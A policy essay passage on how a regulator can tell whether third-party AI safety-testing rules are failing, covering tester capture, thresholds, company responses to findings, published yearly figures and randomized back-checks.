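An AI regulator that relies on a developer's own safety staff, or on evaluators who work inside the company, should bar the managers responsible for the release from setting their pay or dismissing them. It should also require those evaluators to pass on any serious safety information, even if nobody has asked for it, and survey them confidentially. Boeing's survey contained a warning almost two years before the first crash, but the regulator didn't have the results.

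### Warning signs

A payment rule can fail even when everyone follows it. Most signs of failure are visible in ordinary records, but each also has an innocent explanation.

One sign is a tester that almost never reports a problem. Suppose that 30 per cent of models have a serious flaw that a competent tester would find. The chance that such a tester finds nothing in ten campaigns is:

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, or about 3 per cent

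An honest tester can also find nothing by chance. If five honest testers each run ten campaigns, there is a 13 per cent chance that at least one of them finds nothing. The regulator should therefore back-check more of that tester's work, and wait for the results before punishing anyone. The tests themselves may also be at fault. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

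If developers choose their testers, the regulator should compare how often they change testers after bad reports and after clean ones. Suppose developers change testers after 6 of 12 reports with a serious finding (50 per cent), but after only 4 of 28 clean reports (14 per cent). Ordinary rotation would not explain such a gap. Under central assignment, the regulator should instead watch for a rise in objections to testers who have recently criticised a developer.

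Another sign is results that bunch just inside a limit, as the auditors' readings did in Gujarat. If a rule let a model pass when fewer than 5 per cent of attacks succeeded, a cluster of results between 4 and 5 per cent would be suspicious. Developers may have honestly improved their safeguards just enough to pass, so the regulator needs back-checks to tell the difference. With only 20 campaigns a year, it would also have to combine results from many tests or several years before it could conclude much from a cluster.

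If developers have to queue for testing, the rule requires more testing than testers can supply. The average wait can hide this shortage, because a few favoured developers may get a tester at once while others wait for months. The regulator should look at the longest waits and which developers face them.

The departure of small firms is harder to detect, because a company that gives up on a model doesn't usually announce it. The number of small developers may also fall because of mergers or the cost of computing power. The regulator can ask companies why they dropped out of the process, but it will miss those that never applied.

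### Do companies act on the findings?

A rule can also fail if nobody acts on the tester's report, even when the tester has done everything right. The best evidence on this comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center.

The researchers collected 449 evaluations of frontier AI systems that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings. They selected 211 findings that were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

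For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings, or 86 per cent. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and in only one case was it a binding measure.

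The 86 per cent figure may overstate how many serious findings companies ignored, because a developer that fixed a flaw without crediting the tester would count as not having responded. For example, OpenAI's replacement of a weak variant of GPT-6.2 Astra would not have met the study's standard if only SecureBio had described it in public. If developers had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true share without a response would be 43 per cent. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure, which is a good reason to require a written answer.

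The study also provides little information about confidential reports, and developers may respond more readily to a problem they hear about before release. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' report in favour of outside auditing. That doesn't change the counts, but deciding whether a response is "proportionate" takes judgement, so having someone else repeat the classification would be useful.

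The researchers compared AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A payment rule can include response, repair and verification at fairly low cost. For each serious finding, the developer would have to say whether it had fixed the problem, restricted the model, or decided to do nothing, and in that case why. The tester would then check the fixes. The invented budget has $100,000 in reserve for repeat tests, which would cover a few simple ones.

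### Figures to publish every year

A regulator could publish most of the evidence about its rule on one page. The invented figures below show a rule that is failing by its third year, although the number of campaigns has not changed.

| Measure | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns completed | 20 | 20 |
| Campaigns in which the tester reported a serious problem | 7 | 2 |
| Further campaigns in which only the back-check found one | 1 | 6 |
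| Serious findings from testers that led to a documented change | 9 of 12 | 1 of 3 |
| Testers' staff who reported pressure in a confidential survey | 5% | 20% |
| Median cost of a campaign | $3 million | $2.4 million |
| Median wait for a tester | 4 business days | 15 business days |
| Models submitted by developers with revenue under $500 million | 6 | 2 |

Testers and back-checks together found serious problems in eight campaigns in each year, so the models were probably about as risky as before and the testers were missing or hiding more. Someone who saw only the first two rows would think that models had become much safer. The lower cost may also be a sign that testers were doing less work, but they could instead have become more efficient, so the cost needs to appear beside the back-checks.

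The regulator should also publish the longest wait, the number of objections to testers and the number of serious findings still unanswered. If the rule lets developers choose their testers, the regulator should also publish how often they changed testers after good reports and after bad ones. It can publish totals like these without describing how to get past any safeguard.

The regulator should start collecting these figures a year before the rule takes effect, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether small developers left because of the rule or were already leaving. A public auditor such as GAO should have access to the underlying records, since the regulator has its own reasons to make the rule look successful.

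The regulator could also build small experiments into the rule. There are too few frontier developers to put half of them under a different law, but the regulator could randomly assign each campaign a back-check of 10 or 30 per cent, without telling the testers the size until they had filed their reports. That would show how many more problems the larger back-checks catch. To find out whether the threat of a larger check makes testers more careful, the regulator would have to tell some of them the size in advance.
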